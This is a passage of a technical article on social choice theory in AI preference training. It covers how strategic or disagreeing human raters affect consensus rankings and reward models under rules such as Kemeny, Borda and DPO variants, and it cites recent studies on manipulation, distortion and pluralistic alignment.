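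The shortest written proof found for the two-rater case is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so it is impractical to check by hand. Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, has verified the whole theorem, including the two extensions.

Each requirement is necessary. A rule that always returns the same order is strategyproof and anonymous, and one that copies a chosen rater's ranking is strategyproof and unanimous. The theorem covers only rules that return a single order, so it does not rule out lotteries. If the developer draws one rater at random and uses that ranking, nobody gains by lying, because a rater's report matters only when it becomes the result. In the running example, this *random dictatorship* returns BAC with 60 percent probability and ACB with 40 percent.

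### How much a rater can gain

Nearly every usable rule can be manipulated, and Lederer measures how much raters can gain by doing so with the *incentive ratio*. A rater's utility is the number of pairs on which the consensus agrees with their sincere ranking. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a rater can multiply this utility by lying, over all profiles of any size. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. In the running example, lying under Borda raises the 60 raters' utility from two pairs to three, a factor of 1.5, but the factor can be much larger in other profiles.

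| Responses | Pairs | Borda | Kemeny | Minimal Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | unbounded | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | unbounded | 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | unbounded | 20 to 28 | 6 |

The exact Kemeny ratio is unknown, but for m responses it provably lies between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2. At the upper limit, a rater who agreed with the consensus on one pair could lie to make the consensus match their true preferences on every pair.

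Borda's ratio is infinite because a rater with no correct pairs can sometimes gain one, and any increase from zero counts as infinite. Suppose six raters report the six possible orders of three responses, one each. All three responses tie, and the developer breaks the tie alphabetically, giving ABC. The rater who holds CBA has no correct pairs. By reporting BCA, this rater changes the output to BAC, which gets one pair right, B over A. Under Kemeny, a rater with no correct pairs can't gain anything.

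The *Minimal Compromise rule* has the lowest ratio of the rules that Lederer analyses, m − 2. It orders responses by the worst position that any rater gives them. Lederer proves that no unanimous rule can have a lower ratio if it scores responses by how often they appear in each position. But the rule would be a poor choice for a large panel, where almost every response will probably come last in somebody's ranking. In the running example, A comes first because its worst position is second, while some raters put B last and others put C last. If one BAC rater reports BCA, all three tie. If the developer breaks ties in favour of B and then A, that lie changes the consensus from ABC to BAC. Under Borda with the same tie-breaking, this change takes 20 lies. A careless rater could cause the same change by mistake under the Minimal Compromise rule.

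The incentive ratio also doesn't show how often a rater gets the chance to manipulate a rule, or how much they need to know.

### A weaker guarantee that Kemeny meets

Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed a weaker standard, *betweenness strategyproofness*, in 2014, and Lederer cites their proof that Kemeny always meets it. Under this standard, a rater can never, by misreporting, change the output to an order between their sincere ranking and the output that honest reporting would have produced. An order is between two others if it ranks every pair they agree on the same way they do.

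Let t be the sincere ranking, o the honest output, z an order between t and o, and r a false report. Let d be the Kendall distance and C(x) the total distance from x to the other raters' rankings.

1. Kemeny chose o over z when the rater was honest, so C(o) + d(t, o) ≤ C(z) + d(t, z).
2. Because z lies between t and o, d(t, o) = d(t, z) + d(z, o). Substituting this gives C(o) + d(z, o) ≤ C(z).
3. Adding d(r, z) to both sides gives C(o) + d(z, o) + d(r, z) ≤ C(z) + d(r, z). The route from r to o through z can't be shorter than the direct one, so C(o) + d(r, o) ≤ C(z) + d(r, z).

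The order o therefore still does at least as well as z after the lie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule keeps z from replacing o.

A rater who lies successfully under Kemeny therefore always loses at least one pair that they would have got right by being honest, as the fourth rater lost b over c. Nobody can get exactly their sincere order by lying, whereas the 21 raters do so under Borda. The guarantee is useful against raters who want a complete order, but it offers little protection against those who care only about which response comes first.

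### One strategic rater in a trained model

A rater whose comparisons train a model may care about how the model behaves, regardless of the consensus ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define a rater's gain as higher expected utility from the trained model's behaviour. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the weights differ between raters. They also assume that raters choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A strategic rater answers as if their weights were different.

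Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences when a method estimates each rater's weights separately and then combines them. Suppose the first rater cares only about one feature and the second only about another. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, a wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75, and the first rater gets a utility of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, b wins and the first rater gets 0.75.

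The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten of eleven raters value a at about 1 and b at nothing, while the eleventh values b at 0.01 and a at nothing. The method lets any rater express a utility of up to about 10. The eleventh rater can make b win by claiming to care intensely about a feature of b that nobody really values, and this cuts total utility from about 10 to 0.01. The rater only has to answer consistently, because a Bradley–Terry fit assigns a strong preference to anyone who always makes the same choice.

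This is a constructed worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the raters' average estimated utility with an allowance for estimation error. Most reward models instead pool everyone's comparisons, which limits each rater's influence to their share of the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off rater, by pretending to be worse off than they are.

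Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of raters, so the limit for 100 raters is 1 percent. The proof treats choosing a response as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting for a single winner. By that theorem, a strategyproof method that involves no chance and can select at least three outcomes must always follow one rater. That rater's favourite response may be worthless to the other 99, who all love a response that the rater likes almost as much.

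Lotteries don't improve the guarantee. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite that is worthless to the others, and all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Drawing a rater at random and choosing their favourite gives a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 100.

### A median of separate reward models

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate:

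1. Fit separate feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence region around each rater's weights, which narrows as the rater compares more pairs.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Repeat this for every combination of weights that the confidence regions allow, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could behave, by its lowest utility over that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

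Raters gain nothing by exaggerating when the median is used. If a rater wants more of a feature and the median weight is negative, claiming a larger positive weight doesn't change the median. Claiming a negative weight could change it, but only away from what the rater wants. With an average, each exaggeration would shift the result a little.

This argument holds only if raters can treat each feature separately. The method therefore assumes that the developer can set every feature to any level in its range, independently of the others. This assumption often fails for real responses, since adding detail usually adds length. It also fails when the choice is among three fixed responses.

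Under these assumptions, the method would be exactly strategyproof if the weights were known. Because it has to estimate them, a rater may gain by lying, but the gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The constant of proportionality depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover every policy the method might choose, because a lie could lead it to choose any of them.

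The bound requires far more comparisons per rater than most developers collect. Even the most active raters in OpenAI's collective alignment study ranked four responses to each of only 20 prompts, which gives 120 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 1,000 features has 1,000 weights per rater, which 120 comparisons can't determine.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the utility lost compared with the best policy. One part of the bound is proportional to √(d/k), so it shrinks as raters are added. The other is proportional to k√(d/n), so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant.

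The first part relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the panel grows, which happens only if the two are equal in the population. Suppose 60 percent of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 5. The average is 1.4 but the median is −1, and hiring more raters won't close the gap. The method then reduces a feature that, on average, people want more of. Medians generally have this drawback because they don't depend on how extreme the minority's weights are, whether those weights are exaggerated or sincere.

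### Pooled training as a lottery over raters

Ordinary pooled training may be less open to manipulation than methods that model each rater. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model fitted to pooled comparisons gives each rater the same expected utility as a lottery would. For each prompt, the lottery draws one of the raters who might have labelled it and answers as that rater would.

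If raters always choose the response they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof. It is a random dictatorship if each rater's share of the labels is the same on every prompt. The result assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features, that the deployed model faces the same mix of prompts as in training, and that it chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply.

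This follows from the same equation that produced the Borda order, which sets the model's predicted wins for each response equal to its actual wins. If the model picks a winner from each of the three pairs once, honest reports from the 100 raters give A an average of 1.40 wins, B 1.20 and C 0.40. When 21 of the 60 falsely report BCA, A drops to 1.19 and C rises to 0.61, while B stays at 1.20. The 21 are worse off because wins have moved from their second choice to their last.

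Yet the same 21 lies benefit the raters who tell them if the developer trains the model towards the highest-scoring response, because the lies put B first. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a model strongly towards high scores, so the lottery describes the fitted probabilities better than it describes a typical finished model. How much raters can gain by lying therefore depends partly on how strongly the developer optimises the model for the scores.

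Uncertain raters can still manipulate the lottery to some extent by overstating their certainty, and Wojtowicz and colleagues bound how far this makes it depart from a strategyproof rule. Someone who would honestly pick B 70 percent of the time can always pick it instead, which raises B's share of the labels by 0.3 percentage points on a panel of 100. If all the 60 do this and the 40 don't, B's share rises by 18 points.

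Random dictatorship can also lose a lot of utility. Suppose again that the 60 prefer B to A by 1 unit and the 40 prefer A to B by 5. Always choosing A gives an average of 0.7 units more than tossing a coin, but random dictatorship chooses A only 40 percent of the time and gives 0.14 units less than the coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in the worst case. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the first two, people differed mainly in how strongly they felt and rarely wanted opposite things. Among 2,387 people who compared language model responses, random dictatorship left some worse off than a model choosing at random, but so did pooled training and the policy with the highest average utility.

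They also prove that deciding each pair by a separate majority vote is strategyproof in their setting. This doesn't contradict Lederer, because the results of separate votes don't have to form an order. A rater's vote on A against B can't affect B against C, so the rater can't gain on one pair by lying about another. Raters can gain by lying under Kemeny because cycles force the rule to overrule some majorities.

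### Practical limits on strategic rating

In a typical project, a rater sees a small fraction of the prompts and never sees the other raters' answers. If 1,000 people contribute equally to a pooled dataset, each supplies 0.1 percent of the labels. But a developer who merges three rankings per prompt before training gives each rater a third of the weight on that prompt. Volunteers who choose their own prompts can also concentrate on one subject. Random assignment prevents this.

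Kemeny is harder to manipulate than Borda when raters don't know the other rankings. To manipulate Kemeny, the fourth rater in Lederer's example had to know that there was a cycle, which majorities were narrow and how the developer would break ties. Under Borda, a rater only has to guess the main rival to their preferred response and rank it last. This is fairly safe if few others do the same and the response moved up has no chance of winning. A developer who publishes running totals, or reuses the same prompts after publishing results, makes both methods easier to manipulate.

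Audits catch strategic raters less reliably than careless ones. Someone who always reports BCA passes every repeat test, and a person who takes the trouble to manipulate will also answer the obvious questions correctly. But burying a rival means ranking a good response below a worse one. If C contains a clear factual error, the 21 raters who place it above A stand out from the other 79, and the developer can ask them to explain. The statistical filters for colluding raters described earlier can also help if the honest raters share one order. When all three responses are reasonable, the developer can't tell a false BCA from a sincere one by looking at it.

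Developers can also test whether a profile of rankings gives any rater a chance to gain by misreporting. In work on auctions run by neural networks, researchers measure *regret*, the most that a bidder could have gained by misreporting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that these measurements can be too low because the search may miss the most profitable misreport. With four responses, developers can check every possible misreport by a single rater, since there are 24 possible rankings and therefore at most 552 substitutions of one for another. If any substitution would have helped the rater who made it, the developer can treat the affected pairs as unresolved. The test assumes that the submitted rankings are sincere, so it can detect opportunities to gain by misreporting but not whether anyone misreported.

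Payment is the most direct way to change the incentive. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several payment schemes for preference training extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm their report does to the others. In the two-rater example, the lie raises the first rater's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the second rater's by 0.5. A charge of 0.5 would leave the first rater with 0.25, which is less than they would get by telling the truth. The scheme works only if utilities can be expressed in money and raters accept deductions. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

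A bonus for agreeing with other raters is much easier to run, but it can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. Suppose the developer pays each of the 100 raters for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen colleague when comparing A with B. Each of the 40 who prefer A earns the bonus 39 percent of the time by answering honestly and 61 percent of the time by claiming to prefer B. If all 40 respond to that incentive, the profile becomes unanimous for B even though 40 raters still prefer A.

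## Measuring what a single order leaves out

Even if all 100 raters are careful and honest, replacing their rankings with the single order BAC discards how large each majority was, whether the raters form groups, how strongly they feel, and which responses they would accept besides their favourite.

| What the order omits | How to measure it | Value for BAC |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of majorities | Share of raters who disagree with the order on each pair | 40% on B over A, 40% on B over C, 0% on A over C |
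| Groups of raters | Number of raters at each Kendall distance from the order | 60 at distance 0, 40 at distance 2 |
| Intensity of preferences | Best average utility divided by the average utility of the first response | Unknown |
| Acceptable responses below first place | Number of other responses that most raters would accept | Unknown |

The first two measures need only the rankings the developer already has. The other two need new answers from the raters, because raters could feel very differently and still give the same 100 rankings.

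### Majorities that become certainties

Splitting the ranking BAC into training pairs turns majorities of 60, 60 and 100 percent into three equally certain labels. Then only a penalty on large scores or stopping training early limits the gaps between the fitted scores.

With the penalty used earlier (λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores), B leads A by the same amount s as A leads C, and s solves

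σ(−s) + σ(−2s) = λs

The table compares this lead with the lead that matches a 60–40 split. The last two columns show how often the trained model would answer B rather than A if it gave both equally often before training. As before, reinforcement learning multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr).

| Labels for A and B | Lead of B over A | B's share at β = 1 | B's share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
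| 60–40 split | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| Certain, λ = 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% | 99.98% |
| Certain, λ = 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% | over 99.99% |

In the first row, at β = 1, the model answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching* and propose it as a goal for language models, which have to produce a distribution of responses, not just a winner. They also recommend majority labels for other reasons, but those labels make the goal unreachable because they don't record the size of each majority.

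Accurate scores don't fully protect the minority either. At β = 5, a 60 percent majority gets 88 percent of the answers.

Averaged over the three pairs, 27 percent of raters disagree with BAC, which is the Kemeny total of 80 divided by 300 judgements. Keeping the three separate shares is better than keeping only the average, because three fairly clear majorities could also average 27 percent. But fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to the shares without constraints changes the order to ABC, as the Borda result implies. If the developer requires B to score at least as high as A, the best fit gives them equal scores rather than putting B ahead.

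### Who bears the disagreement

Under BAC, the 40 raters in the minority account for all 80 reversed pairs. How the developer combines the distances determines whether that is worse than ABC, which reverses one pair for every rater.

| Order | Distance for the 60 | Distance for the 40 | Total | Largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | 0 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
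| ACB | 2 | 0 | 120 | 2 | 240 |

The Kemeny rule minimises the total distance to the raters' orders. A worst-case criterion minimises the largest distance, and the *squared Kemeny rule* minimises the sum of squared distances, so both choose ABC. The other three orders have higher totals and sums of squares, and none has a largest distance below 2. The Kemeny rule chooses BAC once 51 raters report it, the squared Kemeny rule once 76 do, and the worst-case criterion only if all 100 do.

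The squared Kemeny rule resembles Borda in using squares, but it squares the number of pairs reversed for each rater, whereas Borda squares the number of places each response moves. Borda switches to putting B first at 67 raters instead of 76.

Squaring produces a compromise for a simple reason. Imagine moving from one group's order to the other's, one swap at a time, until all D pairs on which they differ have changed. If a share p of the raters hold the first order, stopping after x swaps gives an average distance of

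px + (1 − p)(D − x)

This is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end, and the consensus is the larger group's order. The average squared distance, px² + (1 − p)(D − x)², is smallest at x = (1 − p)D, so the smaller group moves the consensus in proportion to its size. For the 100 raters, that is 0.8 swaps, which rounds to 1.

Longer rankings allow more compromise. Suppose 60 raters rank five responses one way and 40 rank them in the opposite order. The Kemeny ranking matches the 60 exactly and reverses all ten pairs for each of the 40, for a total of 400 reversals. The squared rule reverses four pairs for each of the 60 and six for each of the 40, for a total of 480.

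However, 20 orders fit that description, and the rule scores them all equally. Five keep the larger group's favourite in first place, and only one puts the smaller group's favourite there. A developer who trains mainly on the top response could therefore adopt the squared rule and follow the minority's preference on four pairs in ten without changing the model's usual answer.

The compromise also makes the result easier to attack. If 80 raters report BAC and 20 report ACB, Kemeny and the squared rule both return BAC. An attacker has to replace 31 rankings to put A first under Kemeny, but only four under the squared rule, because a ranking at distance 3 counts nine times as much as one at distance 1. Under the worst-case criterion, a single careless rater can decide the outcome.

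Neither alternative works with anonymous pairwise data, since both require knowing which judgements came from the same rater. With complete rankings, a developer can report how many raters fall at each distance from the chosen order, whatever rule produced it. These counts show how unevenly disagreement is spread across raters, but not whether the dissenters agree with one another. For example, ACB and CBA are both at distance 2 from BAC, so the counts would be the same if 20 raters gave each of those orders or if 40 gave ACB and none gave CBA. Fitting a mixture of groups, as described earlier, distinguishes these two panels.

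### How much utility an order can lose

A choice can also lose utility in a way the rankings don't show. Consider two cases in which every rater's ranking is the same but the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ. In the first, the 60 value B at 0.2, A at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40 value A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0. The average is 0.46 for A and 0.12 for B, so choosing B yields about a quarter of the achievable utility. In the second, the 60 value B at 1, A at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40 value A at 0.2, C at 0.1 and B at 0. The average is now 0.14 for A and 0.60 for B, so choosing A loses most of the achievable utility.

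*Distortion* is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the chosen method delivers. It is 3.8 for choosing B in the first case and 4.3 for choosing A in the second. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible utilities. If rankings follow utilities exactly, Borda and Copeland have no upper limit on distortion, because supporters of the winning option may hardly care about it.

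Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite bounds by assuming that raters' choices are partly random. Each rater chooses x over y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the rater's utility and κ (β in the paper) sets how strongly the utility difference affects the choice. Raters choose almost at random when they barely care and more consistently as they care more, so the vote shares contain some information about the intensity of their preferences.

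That information is incomplete. Suppose κ is 10 and one of 21 raters values response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 20 value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. A preference of 1 raises a rater's probability of choosing the preferred response from 50 to almost 100 percent, and a preference of 0.01 raises it to about 52.5 percent. The first preference is 100 times as strong but has only about 20 times the effect, so the 20 raters offset the one and every pair splits evenly, even though a has five times the average utility of any other response. No method can identify a as the best response from these shares.

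In general, when each rater gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

*Nash learning*, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, achieves this bound. Reward-based training ends up at the Borda winner if nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues could show only that Borda's distortion grows at most with the square of κ. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this bound to twice the Nash figure and proved the same bound for Copeland.

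| κ | How often a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Borda and Copeland, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Copeland uses only the direction of each majority, so discarding the size of majorities doesn't worsen this particular worst-case limit. Keeping only each rater's first choice does worsen it. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of picking a random rater's favourite grows in proportion to the number of responses.

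### When the comparisons don't match the starting model

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, and reward-based training can do much worse under this penalty. Suppose κ is 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one in 1,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Suppose also that c appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, and that the starting model almost never produces c.

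Both a and b nearly always lose to c. But b has a few devoted supporters, so it beats c slightly more often than a does, and the fitted reward model scores b above a. The drift penalty keeps the language model from reaching c. Training therefore favors b over a, even though b has about a hundredth of a's average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in constructions of this kind the distortion of reward-based training grows exponentially with κ. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion is unbounded at any fixed κ. DPO has the same problem in their model. Nash learning keeps its bound in all these cases because it compares whole mixes of responses within the drift limit.

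Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. They measure this mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparisons to its probability under the starting model. In a typical range of drift penalties, the distortion grows roughly with κ × B. When responses have the same distribution in the comparisons as under the starting model, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion grows only with κ, as it does for Nash learning, though perhaps with a larger constant.

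The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. The first lets the comparisons differ from the starting model's output in any way, while the reply limits the difference and caps the fitted scores. In the example, the starting model produces response *a* about 1,000 times as often as it appears in the comparisons, so the mismatch is at least log 1,000, or about 7. Which result applies depends on the developer's data. Comparisons of the model's own recent responses come close to the favourable case, but a public dataset of other models' responses may not. A developer can check by computing how probable the compared responses are under the starting model.

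Both papers also treat inconsistency as a sign of weak preference, an assumption that matters more for the 100 raters. If raters waver because they are tired, or never waver even when they hardly care, vote shares are a poor measure of how strongly they feel and the bounds don't apply. Raters who never change their ranking, like the 60 and the 40, correspond to an infinite κ, for which the bounds give no guarantee.

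### Aiming for average utility anyway

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order by average utility from anonymous comparisons, but extra assumptions or data can help.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority on each pair then favours the response with the higher average utility. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit can still go wrong, because it gives less weight to raters whose choices are more consistent. With normally distributed features, each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first response in a pair. A rater who splits 50–50 on every pair gets a weight of 0.25, and one who splits 99–1 on every pair gets about 0.01.

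Their remedy replaces the usual loss with the number of comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order, smoothed so that a computer can minimise it. When each response can have any score and every pair appears equally often, this is Kemeny's rule, and it gives BAC for the 100 raters. The Kemeny ranking is therefore also the order by average utility when symmetry holds.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted a set of feature weights to each simulated person, so they knew the true average weights. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from about 63 degrees under the standard fit to 41 degrees under the method, where 0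 is perfect and 90 means no relation. The share of pairs ordered differently from the true average fell from about 12 to 8 percent. Splitting the raters into two groups and fitting each group separately also beat the standard fit, but by less.

The simulated utilities weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption, though it's unclear how much. One language model playing 200 people may also produce milder disagreements than 200 real people would. Two unequal groups with fixed utilities, such as the 60 and the 40, are never symmetric. In an example from the same paper, 70 percent of raters slightly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. The standard fit ranks the 70 percent's option higher however strongly the rest feel, and the Sign Estimator would too, because a narrow majority of the recorded choices were for that option.

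Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, look for extra data instead. They show that DPO, like a pooled reward model, follows the Borda ranking, which can favour responses that nobody likes much. In their example, a third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. Some developers might welcome that compromise, but it doesn't maximise average utility.

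To optimize average utility, DPO needs some information about who gave each answer. If every comparison comes with a second one by the same rater, the developer can estimate how much raters' preferences vary on each pair and partly correct the loss. If every type of rater compares every pair, a loss constructed by Shirali and colleagues eventually leads to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In the running example, it would use the preference for A over C and ignore both comparisons that involve B. They prove that no loss that leads to the right policy can use the rest of the data, so a developer who wants to use all of it has to fit a separate reward model to each type.

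A cheaper way to estimate the loss for an existing consensus is to have a random subset of the raters score the responses, then divide the highest average score by the average score of the response ranked first in the consensus. This again assumes that all raters use the scale the same way.

### Acceptable responses below first place

The 100 rankings don't show where each rater would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. If every rater accepts only their favourite, 60 accept B and 40 accept A. If every rater accepts their top two, all 100 accept A, 60 accept B and 40 accept C. In the second case, training on "B over A" steers the model away from A, the only response that every rater accepts.

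In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked raters directly whether responses were acceptable. The raters were twenty Malaysians. The researchers based the 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online forums and podcasts, covering subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses from different language models, and three raters marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. A rater could accept all three responses or none.

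| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more responses that each won acceptance from at least two of the three raters | 85 of 107 | 79% |
| Prompts with two or more responses that each won acceptance from all three raters | 23 of 107 | 21% |
| Occasions on which a rater accepted more than one response | 225 of 321 | 70% |
| Individual judgements of "acceptable" | 625 of 963 | 65% |

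On most prompts, picking one winner would therefore discard at least one response with majority support. Chua and colleagues also argue that the discarded responses reflect coherent cultural or practical points of view. The 79 percent figure is weak evidence for that, because about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support even if raters had accepted responses at random 65 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, 18 percent of prompts would have had two or more responses with unanimous support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence, but the paper presents only a few examples.

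The study also reports that selecting a single winner exaggerates the lead of the response in position A, which won 57 prompts to B's 36, although B received slightly more acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so A's lead may depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

The study does establish that people asked to accept or reject responses often accept several, which a forced choice can't reveal. Asking raters which responses they would accept adds little work to a ranking task, since each rater only has to mark the lowest-ranked response they would accept. The developer can then count the responses that a majority accepts, and avoid training the model against one of them merely because it came second.

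### Merging the same ratings in five ways

Few experiments test how these losses affect a trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models with DPO on each version, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' responses.

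| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works best. It produced a reduction about 53 percent larger than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one number per response, did about as well as keeping them all. The useful information may therefore have been how strongly raters felt, which averaging partly keeps and majority voting discards.

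The version that required full agreement probably did poorly because raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the responses, which left it with very little data. The outcome measure is also narrow, since lower toxicity scores from one model judge don't show whether the raters in the minority were better served.

Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by a further 0.035, half the difference between the scores from averaging and majority voting.

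### When little is lost

If 95 raters report BAC and five report ACB, the consensus order BAC contradicts only 10 of the 300 pairwise judgements. The squared rule also returns BAC. A has a higher average utility than B only if the five care about the choice between them more than 19 times as much as the 95 do. Halpern and colleagues note that reward models have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

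A single order also leaves out little when error is the only source of disagreement. If raters share one order and one set of utilities, they don't form groups with different preferences, and the order doesn't overlook anyone's unusually strong preference. The sizes of the majorities still matter because they show which responses are nearly equal in quality. Labels that treat the majority's choice as certain exaggerate those small differences.

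Factual prompts usually belong here, since a wrong answer isn't an acceptable alternative however many raters accept it. But a prompt that looks factual can have more than one defensible answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one rater may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer who treats the less popular date as an error would train the model to give only part of the answer.

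## Training on more than a single order

A developer who doesn't want to overrule 40 of the 100 raters has several alternatives to training on BAC. The smallest change is to let disputed prompts influence the model less. The developer can also keep a range of scores for each response, let the model vary its answers, or fit separate reward models to different people. Methods that keep more of the disagreement generally need more data or more computation.

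### Weighting prompts by dispersion

People agree more about the capital of Kentucky than about how to get over a fear, but DPO treats comparisons from both prompts alike. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, give each prompt a weight w that depends on its Mallows dispersion φ. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(w × β × (g(winner) − g(loser))), where w = −2 log φ

Here g is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, and β is DPO's usual constant. The weight is large when raters nearly all agree and zero when they rank at random. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO.

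Few datasets have enough rankings per prompt to estimate φ, so Chen and colleagues use the language model's uncertainty instead. They measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, average this entropy over both responses, and divide by its maximum. Each prompt's weight is the negative logarithm of that fraction, rescaled so that the weights average 1 across the dataset. If a dataset had only two prompts, with entropies at 5 and 20 percent of the maximum, their weights would be 1.3 and 0.7.

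This proxy matched the true dispersion in synthetic data drawn from a Mallows model, but uncertainty about wording is a questionable measure of disagreement among people. A model may be able to generate many phrasings of an answer that everyone accepts, but only one phrasing of an answer that half the raters reject. The weight also applies to the whole prompt, so in the running example the unanimous preference for A over C would get the same weight as the 60–40 preference for B over A.

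Chen and colleagues compared MallowsPO with DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue data. With GPT-4 as the judge, MallowsPO won 51 to 61 percent of comparisons, depending on the version, the test data and β. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 42.6 to 43.1 percent, which is less than the reported standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Adding the weights to SimPO raised the win rate from 50.0 to 51.9 percent. A single reward model had labelled all the Llama training pairs, so the weights could not reflect disagreement among raters, and the gains must have another cause. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method beats DPO. *Beyond Pairwise* later used the same entropy proxy to train on choices among several responses.

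A low weight slows training on a disputed prompt, but it doesn't protect the minority if training continues. If preferences split 60–40 in favour of B over A, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of B over A have grown by a factor of 1.5^(1/(wβ)). With β at 0.5, that factor is 2.25 for a weight of 1 and 5.1 for a weight of 0.5, so the model eventually moves further towards B when the weight is lower. Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent result, that the weight multiplies the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

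Other methods use similar weights for the opposite purpose. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by the probability that its label matches the true preference. A label with a weight of one half is ignored, and one with a lower weight is reversed. The method assumes that most labels are right and that the few that don't fit are wrong. If the 40 raters are sincere, their labels are most at risk of reversal.

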